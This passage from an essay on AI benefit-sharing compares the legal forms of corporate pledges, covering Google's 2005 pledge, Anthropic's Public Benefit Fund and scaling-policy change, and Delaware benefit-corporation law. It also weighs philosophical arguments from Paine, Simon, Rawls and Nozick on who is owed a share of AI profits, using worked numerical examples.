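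If researchers expect the developer to break its promise, the promise won't persuade them to work there, and the $8 billion disappears. So even a company that intends to keep its promise has its own reason to make it binding. A fixed penalty of $60 billion would be enough to deter a breach in this example, but not if the profit were $5 trillion and the debt $500 billion. A court order to pay the debt works at any size, because the amount ordered grows with the debt.

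### From a statement to a statute

A promise by a company or a government can take several legal forms, which differ in who can change the promise and who can enforce it.

| Form | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | Can the intended recipients sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent | The company, at any time | Usually nobody | No |
| Company policy | Managers or the board | The board | No |
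| Contract | The parties, if they agree | The parties | Only if the contract gives them that right |
| Provision in the company's charter | The board and a majority of votes, unless the charter requires more | Stockholders | Only as stockholders |
| Shares given to an independent holder | The holder, within its own rules | The holder, and for a charity a state attorney general | Sometimes, if a trust names them |
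| Statute | The legislature | Government agencies and courts | Often, if the law entitles them to something |

Even a statement of intent has some legal weight if the company sells shares to the public. Investors can sue over a false claim in a prospectus, although courts usually dismiss cases about vague aspirations, which lawyers call puffery. Such suits don't help the public when a company makes a promise sincerely and later changes its mind.

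### What became of Google's 1%

In 2005 Google committed 1% of its profits and equity to philanthropic work through its division Google.org, according to the Los Angeles Times. Google put the equity at about 3 million shares, then worth roughly $1 billion, to be used over up to 20 years. It also gave $90 million to a separate foundation.

Google.org's managers could start and stop projects as they liked. They backed an effort to make renewable energy cheaper than coal, which Google ended in 2011, and a system that estimated flu outbreaks from searches, which Google stopped publishing in 2015. In 2017 Google promised $1 billion in grants over five years. Its parent, Alphabet, made about $241 billion in net profit from 2018 to 2022, and 1% of that is $2.4 billion, so the promised grants were less than half of what the profit pledge would have required in cash. Google also gives nonprofits free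 advertising and its employees' time, so whether it kept the pledge depends on how one values advertising space that costs Google little to provide.

The equity is even harder to trace. Google does not appear to have published an account that links its giving to the 2005 shares. After two stock splits, 3 million of those shares would have become about 120 million, worth about $30 billion in September 2025, when Alphabet's value passed $3 trillion. An independent trust that received them in 2005 and kept them would own about 1% of Alphabet today.

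### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic changed a more specific promise in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. The policy was voluntary, and the board could amend it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In the third version, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

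Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It had also hoped its policy would lead to industry standards and government rules, but governments moved more slowly than it expected. The new version of the policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

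The argument about rivals is serious, but Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge in 2023. Any company can give the same reason when a promise becomes burdensome. Anthropic made the change openly, and nobody outside the company had a legal right to object.

Critics still hold the change against Anthropic. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a list of reasons to doubt the company, including this change, from Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy. Dario Amodei replied with his own list of the company's costly choices, which included delaying a model and giving 5% of its stock to the Fund. Reputation does restrain a company to some extent, but Amodei's reply also shows that a company can answer complaints about one promise by pointing to something good it did elsewhere.

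### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic now makes some promises conditional on what its rivals do. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from the company's share-sale filing that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

A second invented example shows the problem that conditional promises address. Two developers are each deciding whether to give away shares worth $50 billion. A developer that gives alone also loses $30 billion of business to its rival, because the rival has more to spend on chips and staff. If both give, neither loses business, and the government spares each $60 billion in taxes. The table shows the result for one developer.

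| | Its rival gives | Its rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| It gives | +$10 billion | −$80 billion |
| It does not give | +$30 billion | $0 |

Each developer is better off not giving, whatever its rival does, so neither gives, although each would be $10 billion better off if both did. Now suppose each can sign a promise that takes effect only if the other signs too. A developer that refuses can no longer gain business from a generous rival, because the rival then owes nothing either. It has to choose between gaining $10 billion and gaining nothing, so both sign.

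If each company's promise depends on all the others joining, one refusal could release everybody. Governments dealt with a similar problem in the Paris climate agreement, which took effect once at least 55 countries producing at least 55% of the world's emissions had joined. A sharing agreement could take effect once developers with, say, 80% of the industry's revenue had signed. A lower threshold would be easier to reach but would leave signatories more exposed to rivals that hadn't signed. The companies would also need to agree on what counts as an equal gift, since a 5% stake is worth less to the public in a fund the company owns than in an independent one.

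Making a promise conditional on other developers joining does not stop the signatories from changing their minds together later. It can also give a company an excuse, because the company can look generous by offering something it expects its rivals to refuse. The condition is well justified for a pause in training, since one company's pause may achieve little if others carry on. It is harder to justify for sharing money, because the Fund's $70 billion would help the people who received it even if no other developer gave anything.

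### What a contract adds

AI companies already write precise conditional contracts with each other. Zinner reports that the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as AMD's chips reached specified delivery and deployment milestones. Anthropic could likewise sign a contract that obliges it to give the Fund the extra shares when Anthropic's share price reaches a set level.

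For a contract to bind a company to share its gains, somebody outside the company would have to be a party to it. American law lets outsiders sue under a contract only if the parties meant to give them that right, and many business contracts expressly rule it out. The parties can also end a contract if they all agree. OpenAI's cap on investor returns was a term in contracts, but the investors welcomed its removal and the nonprofit's board accepted a stake in its place. The attorneys general were the only officials in a position to object on the public's behalf.

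A right to sue also doesn't guarantee that a guardian will win. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, their contract gave an independent board the job of protecting the brand's social mission, but the board owned neither the brand nor the company. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value in the following months, and then sold the Israeli business to a local company against the board's wishes. The board sued, but the judge refused to block the sale, and the two sides settled. Unilever later removed the brand's chief executive and spun off its ice cream business, as Fortune (2026) recounts.

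### What Delaware requires of a public benefit corporation

A company can also write its purpose into its charter, the certificate of incorporation it files with the state. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the charter must name at least one specific public benefit. The directors must balance that benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects. The law doesn't rank these interests or reserve a minimum amount of money for the public.

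The directors' duty is easy to satisfy. They comply if their decision is informed, disinterested, and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director's decision self-interested. The people who are supposed to benefit cannot sue a director for neglecting them, because the public benefit rules create no duty to them.

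Only stockholders can sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's balancing duty, and only if they together own at least 2% of its outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, owning shares worth at least $2 million is also enough. Justia's *§ 367 Derivative suits* (2019) gives an older version of this rule that covered only derivative suits, in which stockholders sue on the company's behalf. The current version covers every kind of suit about the balancing duty. Ordinary Delaware corporations have no such minimum for derivative suits, according to Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching texts.

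Anthropic's listing greatly lowered its threshold. A 2% stake would be worth about $30 billion, but at the IPO price a stockholder needs only about 24,100 shares. OpenAI is still private, so a group would need about $17 billion of its stock at the March valuation.

If Anthropic's share price passed $124.50 and the directors decided to spend on chips rather than add 2% to the Fund, a pension fund with $2 million of stock could sue. It would have little reason to, because the extra shares would dilute its holding. It would also have to show that the directors were uninformed or had a conflict of interest, or that no sensible person would have made that choice. A translator who hoped for a payment from the Fund could not sue unless she and her allies owned enough stock.

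At least every two years, the company must give its stockholders a statement of its objectives and the standards it uses to measure progress, with factual information and an assessment of its success. It must publish the statement only if its charter or bylaws require it. The company can also give up its purpose. Delaware used to require a two-thirds vote for this, but since 2020 a board proposal and a majority vote have been enough, unless the charter sets a higher threshold.

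Courts have had few chances to decide what the balance requires. Boston 25 News notes that the public benefit corporations listed before Anthropic, including the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, were all much smaller. A charter could require far more than Delaware law does. It could oblige the company to issue shares at stated milestones and let the body that receives them veto any change to that rule.

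### Who holds the shares

A completed gift of shares is much harder to undo than a promise, because the company would need the new owner's consent to get the shares back. This protection depends on the new owner being independent of the giver. In 2015, Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, founded the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and promised it 99% of their stock in Facebook, a holding worth some $45 billion at the time. They set it up as a limited liability company, the form Anthropic later chose for its Fund, and Zuckerberg kept voting control of the shares.

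This form let the couple make grants, invest in businesses and pay for political campaigns from the same organisation, and change direction without asking a court or a regulator. In its early years the initiative supported education, immigration reform and criminal justice reform as well as science. By 2025 it had wound down its social advocacy, and that November the couple made Biohub, their network of biology research institutes, the main focus of their giving. The Primary School, a free school in California that Chan co-founded and the initiative funded, announced in 2025 that it would close the following year.

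The families at the school had no claim on the 99%, because the pledge never named a cause or a group of people. The couple could keep the pledge in full and still withdraw support from people who had come to depend on it. They did give away a great deal of their own money, and medical research may well do more good than what it replaced.

Denmark has an example of a more durable arrangement. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk through a holding company with about 28% of the shares and 77% of the votes, and uses its returns to fund research and humanitarian work. The foundation has no owner, and it cannot change its purpose without permission from a public authority. Novo Nordisk is one of Europe's most valuable drug companies, so control by an independent foundation need not stop a company from raising money or growing.

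A legally separate holder can still have limited independence, as the overlap between OpenAI's two boards shows. Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic's Trust needs a committee's consent for its fourth director, and that the founders will probably control that committee. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can also overrule the Trust.

If Anthropic gave its Fund's shares to outsiders, the recipients would probably gain votes as well as money. According to thezvi, the Fund holds stock without general voting rights, but Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states that such shares generally become voting shares when they pass to an unaffiliated owner.

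An irrevocable gift may lock in a mistake. OpenAI's complaint that the cap kept investors away might have been right, and a fund set up for translators might be useless if AI harmed some other group instead. A reasonable compromise is to let the company increase the gift whenever it likes but reduce it only with the consent of an independent holder or a court.

### What a statute adds

A legislature can give individuals a right to a payment, something almost none of the voluntary promises do. For example, a person who thinks the US government wrongly refused her a Social Security pension can appeal and eventually go to federal court.

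Alaska's experience shows how much depends on how a promise is worded. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the law already fixed the amount. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that the legislature has to approve the money every year and the governor can veto it. The fund's principal is safer because the state constitution protects it, and legislators can remove that protection only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber and the voters' approval.

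A company that has become very rich can lobby to repeal a statute, but it cannot end a contract unless the other party agrees. A contract, however, binds only companies that choose to sign it. A legislature could combine the two by letting companies register their pledges and letting an attorney general sue over broken ones, much as states already supervise charities. Companies could still choose whether to promise, but they could not withdraw a registered promise on their own.

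### The main commitments compared

| Commitment | Size | Trigger | Who decides where it goes | Legal tie | Who can enforce it | Published reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | 26% of OpenAI in October 2025, plus a warrant | Already transferred; warrant needs a tenfold share price after 15 years | The Foundation's board | Shares in a separate nonprofit; agreement with California | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Yearly tax filing; company's yearly mission report |
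| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 847 million shares, about 4.6% after the IPO | Already issued; further 2% steps at the board's discretion | Anthropic | Company that Anthropic owns | No known outside party | Yearly public benefit report; more on governance promised |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | 80% of their wealth, about $113 billion at the IPO price | "Eventually" | Each founder | Non-binding pledge | Nobody | Share gifts by founders who are directors or officers |
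| Anthropic's employee matching | More than 550 million shares reserved | An employee's donation | The employee | Terms of the programme | Probably the employees who take part | Cost in company accounts |
| SpaceX and Musk's shares for children | Two shares per child, about 140 million in all | December 2026 for SpaceX, after mid-June 2027 for Musk | Nobody, since every account gets the same | Company agreement; personal pledge by Musk | Nobody named before transfer | Securities filings |
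| Claude Corps | $150 million | Three cohorts from October 2026 | Anthropic and its partners | Employment and grant contracts | Fellows and hosts, under their contracts | Evaluation by Social Finance |
| Google's 2005 commitment | 1% of equity and profits | None after the announcement | Google | Public statement | Nobody | No account that matches gifts to the 1% |

OpenAI's arrangement has the strongest legal backing of those in the table. SpaceX's is the simplest to check, because anyone can see whether a share has reached a child's account.

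### What an outsider would need to see

Anthropic does more than Delaware law requires. Anthropic (2026) is a public benefit report, which the company plans to publish every year, with a chapter on whether everyone shares in AI's benefits and a commentary by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith." Her examples there, such as health workers who use Claude to track Ebola, show how people use the product but don't account for any money given away.

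In October Anthropic had not said whether the Fund's stake would have a ceiling, Business Today noted. To check a pledge of shares like this one, an outsider would need the company to publish:

- the full terms, including the baseline price, whether the 50% rises compound, and any ceiling
- the number and class of shares the Fund holds, and the company's fully diluted share count, every quarter
- the Fund's governing document, with the names of those who can amend it, close it or return its assets to the company
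- every sale, loan and grant, with the date, amount and recipient, and a note of any spending the company had promised before the Fund existed
- the board's decision at each milestone, with reasons if it adds nothing
- an independent auditor's opinion on the figures
- who, if anyone, can sue, and in which court.

Anyone with that information could check the Fund's growth with simple arithmetic. If the board approved the first addition, for example, the Fund's holding should rise from 847 million shares to about 1.21 billion, less any shares it had sold or given away.

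## Why would anyone be owed a share, and how large a share?

Anthropic could describe the shares in its Fund as a gift or as payment of a debt. The shares would be worth the same, but the public could reasonably expect different things of the company. A giver chooses the recipient, the amount and the date, and can stop next year without wronging anybody, but a debtor has none of these choices. A tenant who gives her rent money to a cat shelter still owes her landlord the rent. Likewise, if AI companies owe something to the translator whose pay fell by $4,500, they can't settle it by matching their employees' donations to AI safety research.

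Thomas Paine proposed payments to every citizen in the 1790s, writing in *Agrarian Justice* that "it is a right, and not a charity, that I am pleading for." Anyone who claims such a right has to explain where it comes from, because the reason for a debt determines who can claim it and how much they are owed. People have offered five main reasons why AI developers, or everyone who profits from AI, might owe others a share.

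### Payment for training data

The line "AI wouldn't exist without you", from Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), captures the most popular of these reasons. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. AI models could not do what they do without the people who produced their training data.
2. People whose work goes into a product deserve part of what it earns, unless they gave the work away or somebody paid them for it.
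3. Most of the people whose work trained AI did not agree to that use and received nothing for it.
4. So developers owe them part of what AI earns.

The first premise is true of all these people together but hardly true of any one of them. Suppose a model learned from 10 trillion words, and the writers split 10% of Anthropic's yearly revenue of about $68 billion by word count. Somebody with 10,000 words of old forum posts would get $6.80 a year, and a novelist with a million published words would get $680.

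The second premise is too broad, since a maths teacher contributes to her pupils' later earnings but has no claim on them. Google and Facebook also gave many people free services in return for their data. But people accepted that exchange, if they noticed it, to search the web or talk to friends, and their data may now help a machine do their jobs. The translator has a better claim than most if her published translations helped train the system that cut her pay.

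Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018), in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, argue that people get so little for their data because the buyers are too powerful. Companies treat data as a by-product that they are free to collect, and most users don't know it has any value. They compare the market for data to a monopsony, in which a buyer faces so little competition that it can hold the price down. They cite an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, where researchers varied the pay at random and found that lower pay drove away few workers. The elasticity, which measures how strongly the supply of work responds to pay, was well below 1. Their own early estimates from a Microsoft programme that rewards web searches with loyalty points were lower still. With an elasticity of 0.5, an employer makes the most profit by paying a third of what the extra work is worth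 to it.

So the low price that people accept for their data is poor evidence of its value. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues don't claim to know the right price either. They say it depends on details that nobody has measured, and that companies do part of the work by recording and organising the data, but they doubt that contributors' fair share is negligible. Two of the five authors worked at Microsoft, which they acknowledge might benefit if users began to see themselves as producers.

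Another question is whether browsing the web is work at all. *Is Data Labor?* (Jonker, 2024) distinguishes the everyday idea of work from the one behind labour law. People ordinarily think work deserves thanks and pay because it takes effort and matters to others, and scrolling through a news feed hardly qualifies. Labour law exists because workers usually bargain from a weak position, as do users who can't easily leave a platform. Jonker therefore thinks the law could help users form data unions and hold data strikes. The case for bargaining is persuasive, but it leaves the size of the payment for the two sides to agree.

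Paying each person for the value of their own data can lead to very unequal payments. *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2019), a working draft, simulated payments on ten datasets, basing each person's payment on how much worse a model would perform without their data. In some cases the payments were much more unequal than incomes in the United States, and in many cases the median payment to one demographic group was less than 80% of another's. The simulations used simple classification tasks, so the numbers may not carry over to chatbots. But a small group produces much of the content on sites such as Wikipedia and YouTube, and paying strictly by contribution would favour that group.

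Vincent (2026) now prefers to charge the company without working out what each person contributed. Tax authorities would presume that some share of the excess profit from a powerful AI system, perhaps 50%, came from public data. A developer could lower its bill by proving that it had licensed its data or otherwise acquired it fairly. If a system made $10 billion a year in excess profit and the developer could account for half its data, the taxable amount would fall from $5 billion to $2.5 billion. A developer that had paid for all its data would owe almost nothing, as one would expect if the debt is for unpaid work. The 50% is a placeholder, and Vincent accepts that tracing a model's abilities to their sources will always be imperfect.

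An article in Publishers Weekly compares social media posts to natural resources, which have value in the aggregate, and argues that AI companies owe a debt to the public. Schneier on Security's *The AI Dividend* also starts from the public's unpaid contribution of data, and takes Alaska's equal payments as its model. Equal payments would give someone who has never been online as much as a novelist. That is hard to defend as payment for work, but it makes sense if the knowledge in the data belongs to everyone.

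### A common inheritance

Paine made this kind of argument about land:

1. Before anyone farmed the earth, it belonged to everyone.
2. A farmer who improves a field owns the improvement but not the land itself.
3. Nobody could separate the two, so landowners ended up with both.
4. So every landowner owes the community rent for the land.

Paine proposed to collect the rent when property passed to heirs, because that would trouble people least. A national fund would receive a tenth of each estate, and more if the heirs were distant relatives. He estimated that heirs in England inherited £43.3 million of property each year, of which the fund would receive about £5.7 million. Everyone would get £15 at 21 and £10 a year from age 50. The rich would get the same as the poor, since they had lost the same birthright.

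In the AI version of this argument, humanity's accumulated knowledge takes the place of the land, and a developer owns only what it has added. One weakness of the comparison is that fencing a field stops everyone else from using it, while training a model on Wikipedia leaves Wikipedia available to everyone. Paine wanted to compensate people for being shut out of the land, but AI developers don't shut anyone out of the knowledge. They may still take something scarce, such as the readers and customers who used to pay the people who produced that knowledge.

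Herbert Simon, a Nobel-winning economist and AI pioneer, based his version on what people gain from shared knowledge. He observed that people in rich countries earn more than people in poor countries mainly because they have access to more technology, better organisation and better government, not because they work harder. He called these advantages social capital. Comparing the richest countries with the poorest, he judged that social capital produces at least 90% of income in a society like the United States, which could justify a flat income tax of 90%. He suggested that 70% would be enough to pay for all government programmes and give every inhabitant about $8,000 a year. People would keep 30% of their income, three times what he thought they had earned by themselves.

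Simon's 90% figure is questionable. If every American stopped working, income would fall by nearly 100%, so the same reasoning could credit all of it to the workers. When a product needs two things, removing one doesn't show how much each contributed. Simon does show that nobody earns a modern income alone, and the same is true of AI companies. Since no living person made most of the knowledge behind that income, equal division is a reasonable starting point, and nothing in the argument limits the inheritance to one country.

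The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, to whom Simon was replying, is less interested in where wealth came from. In an essay that New Savanna (2014) quotes, he argues that a basic income would promote "real freedom for all" by giving people the material resources to pursue their aims. On this view, a legal right to start a business or care for a parent doesn't make people really free to do so if they can't afford it. Van Parijs wants the basic income to be as high as a society can sustain, whatever fraction of the economy that takes.

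### Compensation for lost work and for risk

The translator might say that she wants only her $4,500, not rent on humanity's knowledge. She would argue that people who profit by harming others should compensate them for the loss, and that AI developers profit from systems that take other people's work.

As a general rule, this would forbid most competition. A bakery that opens across the street from another doesn't owe it the lost sales, and carmakers never compensated the people who drove carriages. Economists often count a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they pay. But compensation she never receives doesn't help the translator pay her rent. If everyone else gains from a change that costs her part of her living, it seems unfair not to compensate her.

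Governments have sometimes accepted this. From 1962 until it stopped taking new cases in 2022, the US programme Trade Adjustment Assistance helped workers who lost their jobs to imports. Taxpayers funded it, which made sense because most of them gained from cheaper goods. If AI developers keep only about 2% of the value they create, as the innovators in Nordhaus's study did, most of the gain from cheaper translation goes to the businesses that buy it and their customers. Those businesses and customers would owe the translator more than the developer does, and a general tax would be the simplest way to collect what they owe. The amount would depend on what she lost and how long she needed to recover, not on how profitable AI became.

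AI developers may also owe people for putting them at risk. When American regulators weigh the cost of safety rules, they value each prevented death at about $13 million. At that rate, compensation for a one-in-a-million annual risk of being killed by an AI system would be $13 per person, or $4.4 billion a year for everyone in the United States. For a one-in-a-thousand risk, it would be $13,000 per person and $4.4 trillion in total, far more than AI companies earn. The companies could not pay that, and people would have a much better claim to a lower risk than to money. Payment also doesn't make it acceptable to impose a risk on someone who would have refused it.

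### Fair terms of cooperation

The political philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know what position they would have in it. He thought they would first protect equal basic liberties, then insist on fair opportunity, and then accept inequalities only if these did the most for the worst-off. This last condition, the difference principle, applies to what Rawls called the basic structure of society, which includes its constitution, property law and economy.

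*Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) extends the principle to AI. Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that AI has become part of the basic structure because it now influences who gets bail, welfare, credit and jobs. An AI system in such a role must therefore leave the worst-off as well off as any alternative design would. If a welfare office could choose between a program that raises the poorest claimants' income by $200 a year and a costlier one that raises it by $500, the cheaper program would fail this test even though it helps them.

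The argument is convincing for a system that decides who gets welfare, but it takes a further argument to show that the company behind the system owes anyone part of its profits. Rawls wrote his principles for institutions, and *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) recounts objections from some of his contemporaries that he had overlooked individual conduct. Rawls also described his theory as an ideal one, which makes it harder to apply to companies operating under imperfect laws.

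Gabriel argues that people who build technology have a duty to support fair institutions and not to undermine them. A company could meet this duty by paying its taxes and would breach it by lobbying to abolish them. On this reading, companies have to let lawmakers decide the size of the share. Like Huang and Manning, Gabriel also wants to prevent some inequalities, in his case through the design of AI systems.

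### A company's own word

A company can also owe a share because it promised one. This doesn't depend on a theory of justice, and it holds even if the company would have owed nothing without the promise. How much it owes depends on what it promised, so OpenAI's cap created a debt whose size was fairly clear to anyone who knew the terms, while Google DeepMind's mission creates almost none.

It is less clear who can complain when a company breaks its promise. Donors certainly can, and so can researchers who turned down better-paid jobs because they believed the promise. The translator may never have heard of it, so she may not have relied on it. But if someone promises a dying friend to look after his daughter and then neglects her, he has failed the daughter too, even if she is too young to know about the promise. OpenAI's donors gave money for the benefit of humanity, which puts humanity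 in roughly the daughter's position.

### Who would receive how much

Suppose the AI industry makes $1 trillion a year in profit. For each reason, the table shows who would receive a share and roughly how much, applying Paine's tenth and Simon's 90% to AI profits, although neither figure was originally about them.

| Reason | Who receives it | What decides the amount | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
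| Training data | People whose work trained the models | What the data added, minus what developers already paid for it | $500 billion at Vincent's 50%, or nothing if developers licensed all of it |
| Common inheritance | Everyone equally | How much of the value comes from shared knowledge | $100 billion at Paine's tenth, or $294 per US resident; $900 billion at Simon's 90%, or $2,647 |
| Compensation | People who lose work or bear a risk | What they lose | $45 billion if 10 million workers each lose $4,500 |
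| Fair terms | Mainly the worst-off | Whatever leaves them best off in the long run | No fixed amount |
| A promise | Whoever the company named | The wording | $50 billion for a promise of 5% |

In this example, a 5% pledge would cover the workers' losses if all of it went to them, but it would pay only half of Paine's rent. The amounts owed for each reason can't simply be added, because a dollar of profit from unlicensed writing may also count as part of the common inheritance. A government could combine the reasons by first compensating people who had lost work, then dividing the rest equally. A disabled man who has never worked or posted anything online would get nothing for training data or lost wages, but he would have the same share of the inheritance as everyone else and probably the strongest claim under the difference principle.

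### The objection from property

Robert Nozick, Rawls's colleague at Harvard, rejected the idea of distributing wealth according to a pattern. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he imagined a society with whatever distribution the reader thinks fair. A million basketball fans then each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, earning him $250,000. The result is unequal, but it came from voluntary payments, and a government could restore the old pattern only by continually interfering with people's choices. AI companies could make the same defence, since investors, employees and subscribers all deal with them voluntarily.

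Nozick's defence covers only property that people acquired fairly. Developers took much of their training data without asking, so his defence doesn't obviously cover them, and he thought that past injustices required correction. He also held that taking something out of common ownership must not leave others worse off. The Cato Institute's *Agrarian Justice: Excerpt* similarly treats Paine's payment as compensation for people excluded from the land rather than a welfare right. A libertarian could therefore accept some payment for data or inheritance, and would insist that companies keep their contracts.

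This reply would not help the translator much. She never owned her customers, so under Nozick's rules a cheaper competitor takes nothing from her. Nozick also thought that a researcher who invents a medicine and sells it only on his own terms harms nobody, because without him there would be no medicine. By that reasoning, the Chamberlens did nothing wrong in keeping their forceps secret. Readers who find that hard to accept already believe that a person can owe others something he or she made.

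### The objection from incentives

Too large a share can also reduce the total gains, because investors will put less money into AI if the public takes most of the return. The following numbers are invented, but any tax on profits could eventually have this effect.

| Public's share | Yearly gains from AI | Public receives | Owners keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,000 billion | $100 billion | $900 billion |
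| 40% | $900 billion | $360 billion | $540 billion |
| 70% | $600 billion | $420 billion | $180 billion |
| 90% | $200 billion | $180 billion | $20 billion |

The public receives the most at a 70% rate, even though the total has shrunk by two-fifths. A 90% rate would leave everyone worse off. The objection therefore limits the size of the share but doesn't reduce it to zero. The best rate might be somewhat lower than 70%, because a smaller industry would produce fewer cheap programs and new medicines.

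Simon doubted that people would work less if everyone's reward fell by the same proportion, since they mostly compare their incomes with those of others. He thought the question should be settled by experiment. His point is plausible for workers but less so for investors, who can move their money to another industry or country. Vincent proposes instead to tax profits that come from unpaid public data, but not those that come from computing and automation. This would discourage investment less if auditors could tell the two kinds of profit apart, which would be difficult.

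### What "broad" could mean

In its early tax filings, OpenAI wanted the benefits of AI to spread as widely and evenly as possible. These are two different aims. A company can reach everyone with very uneven amounts, or give equal amounts to a few. People who call for "broad" benefits may have any of four standards in mind:

- Equal shares: everyone receives the same amount.
- Priority to the worst-off: a dollar matters more the poorer its recipient is, and in Rawls's strict version the poorest person's position comes before everything else.
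- Enough for everyone: nobody falls below a set minimum, and differences above it don't matter.
- A gain for each person: everyone ends up better off than before, by however little.

The table divides $40,000 of AI gains among four people, each representing a group of the same size. AI has cut the translator's pay by 10% and left the other incomes unchanged. All amounts are in thousands of dollars a year.

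| | Before AI | After AI, nothing shared | Same payment to all | Everything to the poorest | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 120 | 120 | 130 | 120 | 128 |
| Plumber | 60 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 68 |
| Translator | 45 | 40.5 | 50.5 | 40.5 | 49.5 |
| Man without work | 15 | 15 | 25 | 55 | 30 |
| Total | 240 | 235.5 | 275.5 | 275.5 | 275.5 |

With a minimum of $30,000, the standards give these verdicts:

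| Standard | Same payment to all | Everything to the poorest | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Priority to the worst-off | Worst: lowest income is 25 | Best: lowest income is 40.5 | Middle: lowest income is 30 |
| Enough for everyone | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| A gain for each person | Passes | Fails | Passes |

None of the three divisions satisfies every standard. Paine's inheritance argument supports the equal payment, and Gabriel's argument supports giving everything to the poorest, unless that made people stop working. The translator would object to giving everything to the poorest, because she would still be $4,500 short while a man without work had a higher income than she did. If the same $40,000 could be split between them, strict priority for the poorest would leave each with $47,750.

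Equal shares of the gains don't produce equal incomes. The gap between the highest and the lowest income is $105,000 with equal payments, and $79,500 when all the gains go to the poorest. But the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that anyone who wants equal incomes for their own sake has to see some good in narrowing the gap even when this helps no one. Burning $50,000 of the engineer's money, for example, would narrow it. People who favour priority avoid this problem because they care how badly off the poorest are, not how far behind they are.

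Whether a division gives people "enough" depends heavily on the minimum. All three divisions pass at $25,000, only the one that gives everything to the poorest passes at $35,000, and none passes at $45,000. *Getting your head around the Universal Basic Income* suggests a sum that ideally means nobody need be hungry or cold. That is a sensible place to start, but it will cost much more in San Francisco than in rural Alabama.

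The easiest standard for a company to meet is that everyone gains something. Suppose the engineer received $35,200, the translator $4,600, and the plumber and the man without work $100 each. Everyone would be better off than before AI, and the engineer would have 88% of the gains. A developer that says only that AI should benefit everyone has promised no more than this standard requires. A company would still fail it if the translator were even $1 worse off. Paine similarly thought civilisation should leave nobody worse off than if they had been born before it began.

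### What there is to share

So far the comparison has been in yearly income, which is easy to measure and which people can spend as they like. The owner of wealth can also sell it, borrow against it or leave it to her children. At a return of 5%, $90,000 in shares would replace the translator's $4,500 a year. Nobody could vote to cut the payment, though the shares could lose value.

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, objected that equal amounts of money don't put people in equal positions. To get around the same city, a wheelchair user may need a much larger income than someone who can walk. Sen proposed looking at capability, meaning what a person is able to do and be. A free chatbot adds little to the capability of someone who can't read, but may add a great deal for a blind woman who can ask it to describe her mail. Similarly, *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* treats technology transfer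 and the building of local skills as benefits alongside money. Capability is harder to measure than money, and a company could abuse that by giving people training they don't want and calling it a benefit.

People also get status and purpose from their work. In a 1998 study of German workers, Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann found that unemployment lowered people's satisfaction with life by much more than the loss of income could explain. Gabriel makes a related point about self-respect, which Rawls counted among the most important things a society distributes. A fund could replace all of the translator's pay and still leave her without the standing she had when others needed her skill. Some philosophers would say that power should be shared too.

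Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues hope that paid data work could provide some of this. They call it "digital dignity" and contrast it with a basic income, whose supporters expect people to find meaning outside paid work. Brookings' *Should we treat data as labor?*, their summary for general readers, also raises the question of a minimum wage for data. Their hope might hold for a translator who is paid well to correct a model's mistakes, because the job uses what she knows. It seems much less likely to hold for someone who gets a few cents for clicking on search results. On Jonker's account of everyday work, people value a job because it takes effort and somebody needs it done, and paying someone to click doesn't give the clicking either quality.

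## Do people in other countries have a claim?

OpenAI wants AGI to benefit all of humanity, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe their purposes in similarly global terms. But most of the public stakes in AI companies that politicians and companies proposed in 2026 would benefit only Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population. Trump has said that government stakes would make Americans "partners in this revolution" (Avcioglu, 2026).

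AI can also move income from one country to another. Suppose an American airline pays a company in Manila $1 million a year to answer its customers' calls, then replaces it with an AI system that costs $300,000 a year. The airline saves $700,000 a year, an American developer earns $300,000, and the US government can tax the profits of both. The Philippines loses $1 million a year in income, and its government loses the tax it collected on that income. If Americans owned 5% of the developer through a public fund, they would gain a little more, and the call centre's workers would get nothing from the fund. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, whom Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote, warn that AI could reverse what developing countries have gained from joining the world economy over the past half century.

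### Does justice stop at the border?

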